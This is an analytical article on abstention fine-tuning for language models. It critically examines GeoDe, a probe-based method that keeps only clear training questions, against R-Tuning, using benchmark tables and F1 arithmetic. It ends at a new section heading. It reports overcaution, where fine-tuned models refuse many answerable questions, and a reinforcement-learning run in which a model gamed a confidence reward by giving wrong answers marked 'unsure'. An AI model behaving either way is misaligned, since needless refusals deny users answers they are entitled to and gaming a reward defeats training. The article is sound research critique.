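# What language models learn when honesty training keeps only easy examples

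## Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a factual question, it nearly always produces an answer of the right form, such as a city for a "where" question or a date for a "when" question, whether or not it learned the fact in training. Fluent wrong answers are called hallucinations. Abstention fine-tuning tries to reduce them by training the model further on some questions paired with answers and others paired with "I don't know", so that it answers what it can and declines the rest. The problem remains unsolved. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites large evaluations in which even frontier models do not abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this.

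Some newer methods deliberately discard training questions when it is hard to tell whether the model knows the answer, and keep only the clear cases. A model trained this way might learn to use its own knowledge to determine when to say "I don't know", or it might learn to rely on how the question looks. The usual scores do not easily distinguish the two, and the problem starts with how the training data are made.

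In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of this aim, taken from the Analects of Confucius, that a model is honest if it gives the answer when it knows it and admits when it doesn't. Nobody can yet inspect a model and list what it knows, so they treated a correct answer as evidence of knowledge and a wrong answer as evidence of ignorance. They acknowledged that this relies on simplifying assumptions, namely that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is made up rather than a falsehood the model learned, and that the model isn't withholding an answer it has.

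Later work has largely kept the substitution. A *known* question is one that the model answered correctly before abstention fine-tuning, and an *unknown* question is one that it answered incorrectly. The labels therefore depend on the model. On the validation questions of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct answers 65.6% correctly and Qwen3-8B 54.7%, so at least a tenth of the questions must be known to one model and unknown to the other.

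### The recipe

Most later papers compare their methods with *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The original model first answers every question in a training set once. A program then labels a question as known if the opening tokens of the reply contain the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. Known questions keep the reference answer as their training target, while an admission of ignorance replaces it for unknown questions. The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on this data.

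Zhang and colleagues treated replacing answers this way as a variant, R-Tuning-R. Their main version keeps the reference answer for every question and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure", because replacement discards correct answers the model could have learned from. The replacement version nevertheless became the standard baseline for "I don't know" training.

Three questions from their paper show the steps. The replies in the table come from a model Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way, on answers only. We assume here that the original model gives the same replies.

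| Question | Model's reply | Reference answer | Label | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta | Jakarta | known | Jakarta |
| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Music | Physics | unknown | I don't know |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | New York | Miami | unknown | I don't know |

Fine-tuning then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the target:

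loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only the tokens in the target, not those in the question. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. So "I don't know" after the Willenborg question has a high loss at the start, and training changes the parameters until the loss is low. The formula doesn't measure whether the model knows the answer, so using any property of the question, or of the model's state on reading it, that separates the two piles will lower the loss.

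The recipe changes the model's behaviour. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions about people, places and companies, the original LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% correctly. After R-Tuning-R, it attempted 44.0% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right. On subjects absent from the training data, it attempted 30.2% and got 76.1% of those right.

The labels treat a question the original model answered incorrectly once as one it does not know, which is a rough approximation. In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on answers alone, without teaching it to abstain. That model got 66.5% of the ParaRel questions right, 25 points more than the original, so at least a quarter of the test questions went from wrong to right. Perhaps the original model had the facts but gave them in the wrong form, or perhaps fine-tuning taught it how to guess well on this kind of question.

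A model can also guess right by luck, which causes the opposite error. How often such accidents happen depends on how consistently the model answers. If a sampled reply is correct with probability p, two gradings of the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 0.95 and 50% when p is 0.5. The label also depends on the cut-off. In one of their methods, Yang and colleagues drew ten replies per question and counted the question as known if at least one was right. A question that the model gets right twice in ten tries is therefore known by their rule, but will usually be labelled unknown under R-Tuning.

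### What makes an example easy

An obvious way to handle doubtful labels is to leave out the questions that have them. The rule or classifier that decides which questions to keep is a *selector*, and the questions it keeps are the *easy examples*. An example is easy when it is easy to predict whether its label is "known" or "unknown", even if the question itself is hard to answer. If the model clearly can't answer where Blaine Willenborg was born, that question is an easy example, just as the Lion Air question is. *Borderline examples* are those whose label is hard to predict. Researchers measure ease in three ways, which don't always give the same result.

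Low-loss selection keeps the examples on which the model's training error is smallest. It comes from research on image classifiers and mislabelled pictures, where the usual reasoning is that a wrong label is harder to fit than a right one. For abstention data, the measure makes sense only after training has begun. Before then, the model usually assigns a low probability to "I don't know" after almost any question, so nearly all unknown questions have a high loss, including the clearest ones.

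*Agreement among sampled answers.* Zhang and colleagues also tried a version, R-Tuning-U, that needs no reference answers to sort the questions. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness switched on, and the spread of the replies gives an entropy,

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the ten replies that give answer a. Ten identical replies give 0 and ten different ones give 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". R-Tuning-U drops nothing, but a stricter relative does. R-Tuning-01, which An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used for comparison, keeps a question only if all ten replies are right or all ten are wrong. Even these two part ways. Ten different wrong birthplaces for Willenborg make a maximally uncertain question under R-Tuning-U and a perfectly clean unknown under R-Tuning-01. If the model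 says "New York" ten times, R-Tuning-01 still files the question as a clean unknown, while R-Tuning-U puts it among the certain ones, because a firmly held mistake looks exactly like knowledge when nobody checks the answer.

GeoDe, the method of An and colleagues, selects questions by their distance from a probe's boundary. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, here to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. The activations for each question are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point x in a space of many dimensions. A linear probe learns a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, between the questions it predicts the model knows and those it predicts the model doesn't know. GeoDe uses the distance from this boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, as a measure of how clear each case is, and keeps the quarter of the questions that lie farthest away, whichever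 side they are on.

### Two reasons to decline

Suppose two fine-tuned models both reply "I don't know" when asked which river runs through an obscure village. The first refuses because its activations don't favour any river after it reads the question. The second refuses because fine-tuning has taught it to associate rare place names with "I don't know". Both refusals are correct, and no one could distinguish the two mechanisms by reading transcripts.

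The two models behave differently when a name's rarity is a poor guide to what the original model learned. If the training text included a long article about the village, the original model can name the river. The model whose refusals depend on retrieval then answers, while the one that reacts to rare names still declines. If the question is about a very famous city but the original model never learned the answer, the retrieval-based model declines, while the other makes one up because the name is famous.

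*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) supplies the terms used here. *Question-side information* is information in the question that different models could share, such as its topic, its format, or the fame of the person or place. *Model-side information* is specific to one model, such as whether it holds the needed fact or how confident it is. From here on, *self-knowledge* means deciding whether to answer or abstain based on model-side information. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A predictor can score well by expecting this model to fail every history question, without identifying which history the model does know.

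A shortcut of this sort is reasonable. Rare names turn up less often in training text, and a sensible person guessing what a model knows would use that fact. A single model may also use both kinds of information at once. One early claim shows why measurements that try to separate them are necessary. Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, tested on three other sets of questions, and took the good results as evidence that their models respond to known and unknown questions "rather than taking a shortcut based on TriviaQA". One of the three sets consists of 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, all chosen to be beyond the model's knowledge. Their best method declined 87.3% of them. But questions about recent papers are easy to recognize, and a model that had only learned to decline obscure technical titles would have done well too. The result rules out a shortcut specific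 to TriviaQA, but not one that also works on other question sets.

### Scoring a model that may refuse

Accuracy alone cannot score a model that may decline, so researchers cross the original model's result with the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The version in An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, has five cells:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Abstains |
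|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Unknown question | – | N4 | N5 |

N1 and N5 are the successes. N3 counts needless refusals, and N4 counts hallucinations that remain after training. The dash marks questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. The measures leave these questions out, although the ParaRel figures suggest that fine-tuning can produce a fair number of them.

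Two scores come out of the table. Each is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a precision (what share of the model's answers, or refusals, were right) and a recall (what share of the cases that called for an answer, or a refusal, got one):

- F1 for answering has precision N1 / (N1 + N2 + N4) and recall N1 / (N1 + N2 + N3).
- F1 for abstaining has precision N5 / (N3 + N5) and recall N5 / (N4 + N5).

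An and Xu then take the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores as a single measure of reliability.

Suppose we test the fine-tuned model on 100 questions, 60 known and 40 unknown. On the known questions, it gives 48 right answers, 4 wrong answers and 8 refusals. On the unknown ones, it gives 12 wrong answers and 28 refusals. Answering precision is 48/64, or 75%, and recall is 48/60, or 80%, for an F1 of 77.4. Abstaining precision is 28/36 and recall is 28/40, for an F1 of 73.7. The harmonic mean of the two F1 scores is 75.5.

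An abstaining F1 of 96 on SimpleQA is no evidence of skill, because a model that refuses every question would score slightly higher. Such a model has an answering F1 of 0. Its abstaining recall is perfect and its abstaining precision equals u, the share of unknown questions, so its abstaining F1 is 2u / (1 + u). With 40 unknown questions in 100, that is only 57. But SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions collected to be hard for GPT-4, and Llama3-8B-Instruct gets only 6.8% of them right. That makes u 0.932, so refusing everything would score 96.5. The fine-tuned Llama models that An and colleagues tested on SimpleQA have slightly lower abstaining F1 scores, between 94.8 and 96.1, and answering F1 scores between 13 and 19.

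The same effect appears outside the laboratory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual recall, defines a hallucination rate as the share of questions a model does not know that it answers with a wrong guess. On one version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the benchmark. The most likely explanation is that the small model declines nearly all of the many questions it cannot answer.

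Training can push a model to that extreme. In one experiment, An and Xu used reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching its stated confidence to the agreement among its own answers, with no reward for being correct. The model learned to give scattered wrong answers and mark them "unsure". Its abstaining F1 was high and its answering F1 was close to zero. Less drastic cases are common. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that lets models use both retrieved documents and memory, includes a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model called Trust-Align. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The model had learned to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, which puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage on a benchmark that also allows answers from memory, but it still fits the familiar pattern of models abstaining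 correctly more often while answering fewer of the answerable questions.

The harmonic mean gives such trades a low score, since it is 0 whenever either part is 0. Yang and colleagues had earlier used the arithmetic mean of a score for prudent refusals and a score for avoiding needless ones, which gives 50 to both a model that always refuses and a model that never does. No combination of the five cells can show why a model refused. The two models in the obscure village example could produce identical tables, as long as the test questions resemble the training questions.

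### What the borderline questions are worth

Borderline examples have the most label errors, but they may also show the model the most about which cue to follow. Whether to discard them depends on which of these matters more.

The case for discarding is clear. An and colleagues found that their probe did little better than chance on the questions nearest its boundary, and they attributed this to labels that contradict one another. If a model is in the same state for two questions but is trained to answer one and decline the other, it has nothing consistent to learn from the pair.

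Suppose a training set contains only clear cases, where questions about famous names like Lion Air are always paired with answers and questions about obscure names like Blaine Willenborg are always paired with "I don't know". A model could fit this data perfectly by recognizing what it knows or by declining every question about an obscure name, and cross-entropy loss wouldn't favor either. Only questions where fame is a poor guide to what the model knows can separate the two, such as questions about an obscure but well-documented village or a little-known detail of a famous city.

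A selector may or may not remove those questions, depending on how it defines "easy". If the model names the village's river ten times out of ten, R-Tuning-01 keeps the question as a clean known example. A probe that relies on the rarity of names may place the same question close to its boundary, and GeoDe would then drop it. If the model has half learned to decline rare names, the correct river would have a high loss, and low-loss selection would discard the example as if it were mislabelled. But many borderline questions are no use as counterexamples. When the model gets the river right four times in ten, the label from a single grading is close to random and favours neither rule, so dropping the question probably does no harm.

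## Keeping only the questions a probe finds clear

GeoDe discards three quarters of its training questions, and models trained on the remaining quarter score higher than models trained without selection. An and colleagues tested it on two open-weight models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They attribute the gain to removing questions near the probe's boundary, whose labels they consider contradictory. The results favour the clear questions, but the way GeoDe assigns labels makes that explanation doubtful, and several of the comparisons allow other explanations.

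### From 87,622 questions to about 19,400

An and colleagues start with the 87,622 questions in TriviaQA's training set and put 10,000 of them aside for the probe. The original model answers these 10,000, and a second language model judges each reply against the reference answer. A logistic regression then learns to predict, from the model's final-layer activations x, whether the reply was right:

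P(correct) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Next they apply this probe to the other 77,622 questions, compute each question's distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from the boundary, and keep the farthest 25%, about 19,400 questions. The training target is the reference answer if w·x + b is positive and "I don't know" if it is negative. They then use ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs for three passes through the data.

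Four invented questions show the arithmetic, with ‖w‖ set to 1 for simplicity:

| w·x + b | Distance | P(correct) | Target if the question stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | reference answer |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | reference answer |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | I don't know |
| −3.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | I don't know |

If GeoDe kept a quarter of these, only the last would remain. Dividing by ‖w‖ scales every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Ranking the questions by how far P(correct) is from 0.5 would give the same order. GeoDe therefore keeps the quarter of the questions on which a logistic regression is most confident.

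The activations can come from either of two positions. The before-answer version, which An and colleagues call TBG ("token before generation"), uses the last token of the question, when the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. In the after-answer version, SLT ("second last token"), the model first writes its answer, then processes the question and answer together, and the activations come from the final token before the end-of-text marker. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) had used the same two positions to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning across samples, and found that this was possible before the model had generated anything.

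An after-answer probe can use information from the answer, but the fine-tuned model can't, because it has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know" at its first token. It can match the after-answer labels only to the extent that its state after reading the question already contains information about the answer it would give.

The before-answer version labels the 77,622 questions with the probe's predictions, without checking whether the model can answer any of them. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to reproduce those predictions. This has an advantage over grading each question once, because the probe's labels depend on a boundary fitted to 10,000 other questions, where lucky guesses and chance mistakes partly cancel out.

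Systematic errors don't cancel, though. If the probe relies on the rarity of names, the fine-tuned model learns to decline questions about rare names. The training data contain little to correct this, because the same w both labels the questions and selects which ones to keep. The question about the obscure village, whose river the model can name, may fall far on the wrong side of the boundary. If it does, GeoDe keeps it and trains the model to decline it.

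### Changing the labels without selecting

Unlike R-Tuning, GeoDe takes its labels from a probe and then discards most of the questions. A baseline called Probe-Tuning uses the probe's labels without discarding questions, which helps separate the effects of the two changes.

An and colleagues credit Probe-Tuning to Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, but the original work is rather different and concerns long texts: biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. A model wrote ten texts for each prompt, a program split them into single claims, and a filter removed the doubtful claims before the model trained on the rest. One filter compared each claim with a reference document, and the other was a logistic probe on the model's own activations. If the filter removed every claim, a refusal replaced the text.

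The probe filter usually worked better than the document filter. When Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote biographies of new people, reference documents supported 29.6% of its claims before fine-tuning, 69.5% after training with the document filter and 76.6% after training with the probe filter, even though the documents supported only 85.6% of the claims that the probe filter kept. When Newman and colleagues instead kept the same number of claims at random, the figure rose to 53.4%, so about half of the improvement came from something other than choosing good claims. Across Mistral and Llama-2, the probe filter's advantage averaged 5.2 points when the training and test texts were of the same kind and 2.4 points when they were not, such as when a model trained on biographies and then wrote plot summaries.

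The short-answer version in the GeoDe experiments still relies on a probe but trains on reference answers instead of the model's own text. Its probe uses the final layer, while Newman and colleagues got their best predictions from middle layers, so a better probe may well be available.

### The main results

The table gives the combined F1, the harmonic mean of the answering and abstaining scores. All fine-tuning used TriviaQA. Natural Questions (NQ) has 3,610 queries that people typed into a search engine, and SciQ has 1,000 science exam questions. "Prompt only" is the original model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

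| Model and method | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama, Probe-Tuning, before answer | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama, GeoDe, before answer | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama, Probe-Tuning, after answer | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama, GeoDe, after answer | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
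| Qwen, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, Probe-Tuning, before answer | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, GeoDe, before answer | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, Probe-Tuning, after answer | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen, GeoDe, after answer | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

Changing the labels does little by itself. Across two models, two activation positions and four test sets, Probe-Tuning scores higher than R-Tuning in seven of the sixteen comparisons, lower in eight and the same in one. Adding the selection step to Probe-Tuning raises the score in all sixteen, by 2.7 points on average. That consistency is the best evidence for GeoDe, and it extends to question sets not used in training.

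The gains vary a lot, however. Before-answer GeoDe beats R-Tuning by 5.3 points for Llama on NQ, but by only 0.5 for Qwen on SciQ. Qwen originally gets 81.6% of SciQ right, leaving 184 unknown questions, so different results on a handful of them could reverse the half-point gap. The grading is also least certain on SciQ. When An and colleagues had a second model repeat the grading, the two judges agreed less there than on any other set, partly because some questions have several valid answers but only one reference answer. The scores are averages of three training runs, with no measure of how much the runs differed.

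The pattern is similar for two smaller Qwen models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GeoDe beats R-Tuning on all four sets, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it wins on three sets and loses narrowly on NQ, 53.8 to 54.1.

It is unclear whether the main comparisons used training sets of equal size. GeoDe trains on about 19,400 questions, while R-Tuning and Probe-Tuning train on random selections of unstated size. An and colleagues fixed the size at 20,000 in a separate experiment, so the baselines may have been about as large. If the sizes match, R-Tuning and Probe-Tuning serve as controls with randomly selected questions, and the sixteen gains come from the choice of questions. If they don't, part of the difference could come from the amount of data.

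### Better judgement or a looser threshold

A model can improve its combined F1 without getting any better at telling known from unknown questions. For example, given 60 known and 40 unknown questions, a cautious model might attempt 30 of the known ones, all correctly, and 5 of the unknown ones, for a combined F1 of 64.9. If it answers a little more freely, attempting 45 known and 10 unknown questions, the combined F1 rises to 74.2, and both halves of the score rise too. The model may still rank the questions in exactly the same order and have changed only its cut-off for refusing.

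Something like this may have happened with Llama. Compared with R-Tuning, before-answer GeoDe raises Llama's answering F1 by 7.0 points on NQ and 12.0 on SciQ, but raises its abstaining F1 by only 0.3 on each. Most of Llama's improvement outside TriviaQA therefore comes from answering more of the known questions. On SciQ, Qwen's answering F1 instead falls from 86.5 to 81.8, while its abstaining F1 rises from 45.1 to 47.2.

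The share of "I don't know" targets in the training data could cause such shifts. An and colleagues held the set size at 20,000 and varied the share of questions that kept their answers from about 20% to 80%. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers and also more wrong ones, with the largest changes on TriviaQA and SciQ. GeoDe doesn't fix the share. It keeps the questions farthest from the boundary, and the farthest quarter could easily contain a higher or lower proportion of known questions than the full pool. Without knowing the mix for each method, we can't tell how much of Llama's 12-point answering gain on SciQ reflects better judgement.

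On SimpleQA, before-answer GeoDe has a higher combined score than R-Tuning, 30.7 to 25.4, because its answering F1 is higher, 18.4 to 14.6. Its abstaining F1 is slightly lower, 94.8 to 96.1, but even a model that refuses every question would score very high on that measure, since Llama originally answers only about 294 of the 4,326 questions correctly.

If we assume that the fine-tuned models seldom give a wrong answer to a question they originally got right, we can roughly estimate counts from these scores. With R-Tuning, Llama attempts about 84 questions and gets 28 right and 56 wrong. With before-answer GeoDe, it attempts about 224 and gets 48 right and 176 wrong. So the 5.3-point gain comes with about 20 more correct answers and three times as many hallucinations. After-answer GeoDe, with about 38 right and 74 wrong, adds fewer wrong answers for each additional correct one. Whether these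 changes make the model more honest depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and the harmonic mean has no parameter for adjusting that.

### What the prompt contributes

At test time, the prompt for every fine-tuned model included six worked examples before the question, three with ordinary answers and three with "I don't know". The prompt for the original model, whose replies define which test questions count as known, included six examples that all had answers.

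All the abstaining methods shared this format, so it doesn't favour GeoDe over R-Tuning. But the scores combine the effects of fine-tuning and demonstration, and prompting alone can improve abstention considerably. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions in *AbstentionBench* and found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often where they should, without many more needless refusals.

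Comparison with the prompt alone shows how much this matters for Qwen. On TriviaQA, before-answer GeoDe raises Qwen from 63.2 with the prompt alone to 77.6, a gain of 14.4 points. On NQ, the prompt alone gives 59.8, already more than R-Tuning, and before-answer GeoDe adds only 1.8 points. On SciQ and SimpleQA it adds 2.2 points each. The scales of the four sets aren't strictly comparable, but Qwen seems to have learned a good deal about TriviaQA in particular. If it had learned to consult its own knowledge, more of the improvement should have carried over to other short factual questions.

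Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its prompt-only score on SciQ is 10.4 because it hardly ever refuses, and almost any training that gets it to refuse sometimes would raise that score. On NQ, before-answer GeoDe scores 5.3 points higher than the prompt alone.

It is still unknown how the fine-tuned models would behave without demonstrations. This matters because in actual use people seldom put three example refusals before a question.

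### Why the least clear questions still work

To test whether distance measures the quality of a training question, An and colleagues trained Qwen separately on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, on a quarter from the middle of the ranking and on the nearest quarter. These are the combined F1 scores:

| Questions used | TriviaQA, before answer | NQ, before answer | TriviaQA, after answer | NQ, after answer |
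|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 | 74.1 | 58.1 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

The three tiers contain equal numbers of questions, so the amount of data can't explain the order, which is the same in every column. (The ten-sample filter R-Tuning-01 scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, between GeoDe's two versions.)

All six published scores for the middle quarter of after-answer GeoDe (answering, abstaining and combined) are identical to those for Qwen's after-answer Probe-Tuning, though these should be two different models. One run may have been entered in both tables. If so, the true figures are missing for either the Probe-Tuning baseline or the middle quarter, and Qwen's after-answer comparisons deserve less weight.

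A model trained on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary learns to distinguish known from unknown questions quite well, even though its training labels barely distinguish them. It scores 73.2 on TriviaQA, only 4.4 points below a model trained on the farthest quarter and 1.8 below R-Tuning. Refusing at random would give Qwen about 50. This small loss needs explaining, because in the tenth of the questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC is below 0.6. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing would give 0.5.

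Training on the least clear questions still helps, partly because the nearest quarter extends well beyond the nearest tenth, and the probe improves steadily with distance. Qwen also already scores 63.2 with the three demonstrations and no fine-tuning, so training on the least clear questions adds 10.0 points, compared with 14.4 for GeoDe. Much of what fine-tuning teaches may be a general readiness to say "I don't know" instead of making a weak guess, which mediocre labels can also teach.

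Another reason is that GeoDe's algorithm sets each target by the sign of w·x + b, so two questions with the same activations always get the same target. An and colleagues' argument about contradictory labels would hold if the labels instead recorded whether each reply was correct. Labels near the boundary are often wrong about what the model knows, but in the before-answer version they are perfectly consistent with the model's state after it reads the question. There, they mark the same boundary as the distant labels, with a smaller margin on either side.

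If wrong labels do the damage, questions wrongly labeled "unknown" teach the model to decline what it could have answered, while those wrongly labeled "known" teach it to state reference answers it doesn't have, which may encourage it to make up answers elsewhere. In a similar result for long texts, Newman and colleagues found that models trained on accurate reference documents usually made fewer supported claims than models trained on their own writing, and suspected that unfamiliar facts in the documents were to blame. GeoDe may help chiefly because it removes questions whose answers would be new to the model.

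### Less than a quarter is worse

The clearest questions would presumably be the best ones if clarity were all that mattered. An and colleagues tried keeping five different shares of the questions with Qwen. The second column gives the approximate number of training questions, and the others the combined F1:

| Share kept | Questions | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,850 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
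| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Training on the 4,850 clearest questions in the pool produces the worst model in the table. It scores 68.1 on TriviaQA, five points less than the model trained on the 19,400 least clear questions. An and colleagues attribute this to too little data, which may be right. But the clearest questions could also be the least varied, covering only very famous and very obscure subjects. A model trained on those alone would learn little about the cases in between. Training on 4,850 questions drawn at random from the clearest quarter would help separate the two explanations. A score of about 68 would suggest that the cause was too little data, while a much higher score would suggest that it was too little variety.

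The table also shows that GeoDe's lead depends on the 25% setting. At 50% and 75%, Qwen's scores on TriviaQA are within a point of R-Tuning's 75.0. The 25% setting gives the best result on three of the four test sets, and An and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. If they chose it by these scores, 77.6 is probably a little too high, because the best of five noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

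### When a passage contains the answer

An and colleagues also tested the models on prompts that included a passage containing the correct answer. Here "unknown" means that the original model got the question wrong even with the passage, so this tests whether a model can predict its own reading mistakes. A harder version added a second passage on the same subject that did not contain the answer.

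| Method | Combined F1, one passage | Correct | Wrong | Combined F1, added passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 63.7 | 61.0% | 11.8% | 62.1 |
| Probe-Tuning, before answer | 61.0 | 67.3% | 13.0% | 60.8 |
| GeoDe, before answer | 61.8 | 51.5% | 9.2% | 64.5 |
| Probe-Tuning, after answer | 63.2 | 54.8% | 11.9% | 63.5 |
| GeoDe, after answer | 69.3 | 55.8% | 9.2% | 65.7 |

The columns of correct and wrong answers are for the single-passage test, where the original model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Before-answer GeoDe does worse than R-Tuning on this test. It makes the model refuse 39.3% of the questions, compared with 27.2% for R-Tuning, even though the passage always contains the answer. With the extra passage, it does better than R-Tuning. After-answer GeoDe does best in both tests, by a wide margin with one passage.

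With one passage, the two versions differ by 7.5 points, much more than on any set of plain questions. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the state after an answer reflects how the model reached it, such as whether it copied the answer from a passage or recalled it, and that labels based on that state carry over better to reading.

Two of Qwen's failures show that a high probe reading need not mean the model has found the answer, though two chosen failures can't show how often this happens. On the question of where Latin originated, the probe gave the model a 0.605 chance of being right. The figure fell to 0.456 after the passage with the correct answer, "Italic languages", then rose to 0.721 after an additional passage about late Latin texts and Romance languages, which didn't contain the answer. The prediction had moved the wrong way both times, and the model answered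 "River Tiber", which was wrong. When the question was who Anakin Skywalker was, the figure fell from 0.983 to 0.946 with the useful passage and to 0.591 with an irrelevant one, and the model named the actor Jake Lloyd. The probe detected the interference in this case, but its reading stayed above 0.5.

### Questions that nobody should answer directly

The last test used three sets of questions where a direct answer would be a mistake. Alcuna asks about invented entities, such as species that don't exist. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, and SelfAware has questions with no known or agreed answer. An and colleagues report how often each model abstained:

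| Model and method | Alcuna | FalseQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 78.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 98.3% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama, GeoDe, before answer | 98.2% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 85.9% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 78.2% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, GeoDe, before answer | 94.5% | 67.6% | 88.3% |

For Llama, selection makes almost no difference. The one large gain is Qwen's on Alcuna, where selection raised abstention from 78.2% to 94.5%. Qwen abstained on 85.9% with the prompt alone, so R-Tuning without selection had made it worse. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names, unlike invented ones, create an illusion of knowledge. That fits Qwen's result, but so does the possibility that Qwen had simply learned to decline unfamiliar names. An invented species has both an unfamiliar name and no facts for the model to retrieve,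 so Alcuna can't show which of these led Qwen to abstain.

A bigger problem is that a model that refused everything would score 100% on all three sets. Only similar answerable questions can rule that out, and at least one of the sets includes them. SelfAware, introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones chosen for their similarity in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The GeoDe experiments use 1,032 questions, the same number as in the unanswerable part. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports refusals on that part alone. Even with good controls, a high refusal rate on SelfAware would be weak evidence of self-knowledge because, as Seo and colleagues point out, a careful reader can recognize its unanswerable questions from their wording.

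Kirichenko and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling every question according to whether a model should abstain, and counting needless refusals as well as missed ones. On most of their sets, ordinary models rarely refused when they should have answered. Models that have just been trained on thousands of examples of saying "I don't know" are much more likely to refuse needlessly, so the controls matter more for GeoDe than for an ordinary chat model.

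Llama's results on FalseQA may show over-refusal. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) pairs each false-premise question with a minimally edited question whose premise is true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" is paired with the same request about Bill Gates. The test set has 687 pairs, or 1,374 questions, which is the size An and colleagues list for FalseQA. If Llama's abstention rate of 92.4% covers all of them, Llama refused about 1,270 questions. At most 687 of those had false premises, so it refused at least 583 of the 687 answerable questions, or about 85%. If the rate covers only the false-premise questions, it gives no information about the answerable ones.

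"I don't know" is also an odd reply to many of these questions. Hu and colleagues found that large models would compare the size of tigers' eggs and chickens' eggs, but mostly answered correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. The best reply would have used that knowledge to correct the premise. An and colleagues count a fine-tuned model's reply as abstention only if it contains "I don't know", so a correction such as "tigers don't lay eggs" would lower the score.

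Hu and colleagues wrote the true-premise partners to stop models from learning to recognize the style of a trick question instead of checking its premise. Separate refusal rates for the two halves of FalseQA would show whether GeoDe's models check the premise or react to the style. A model that checks the premise should refuse the question about Edison and answer the one about Bill Gates, while a model that reacts to the style would refuse both.

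## Other ways of picking examples for abstention training

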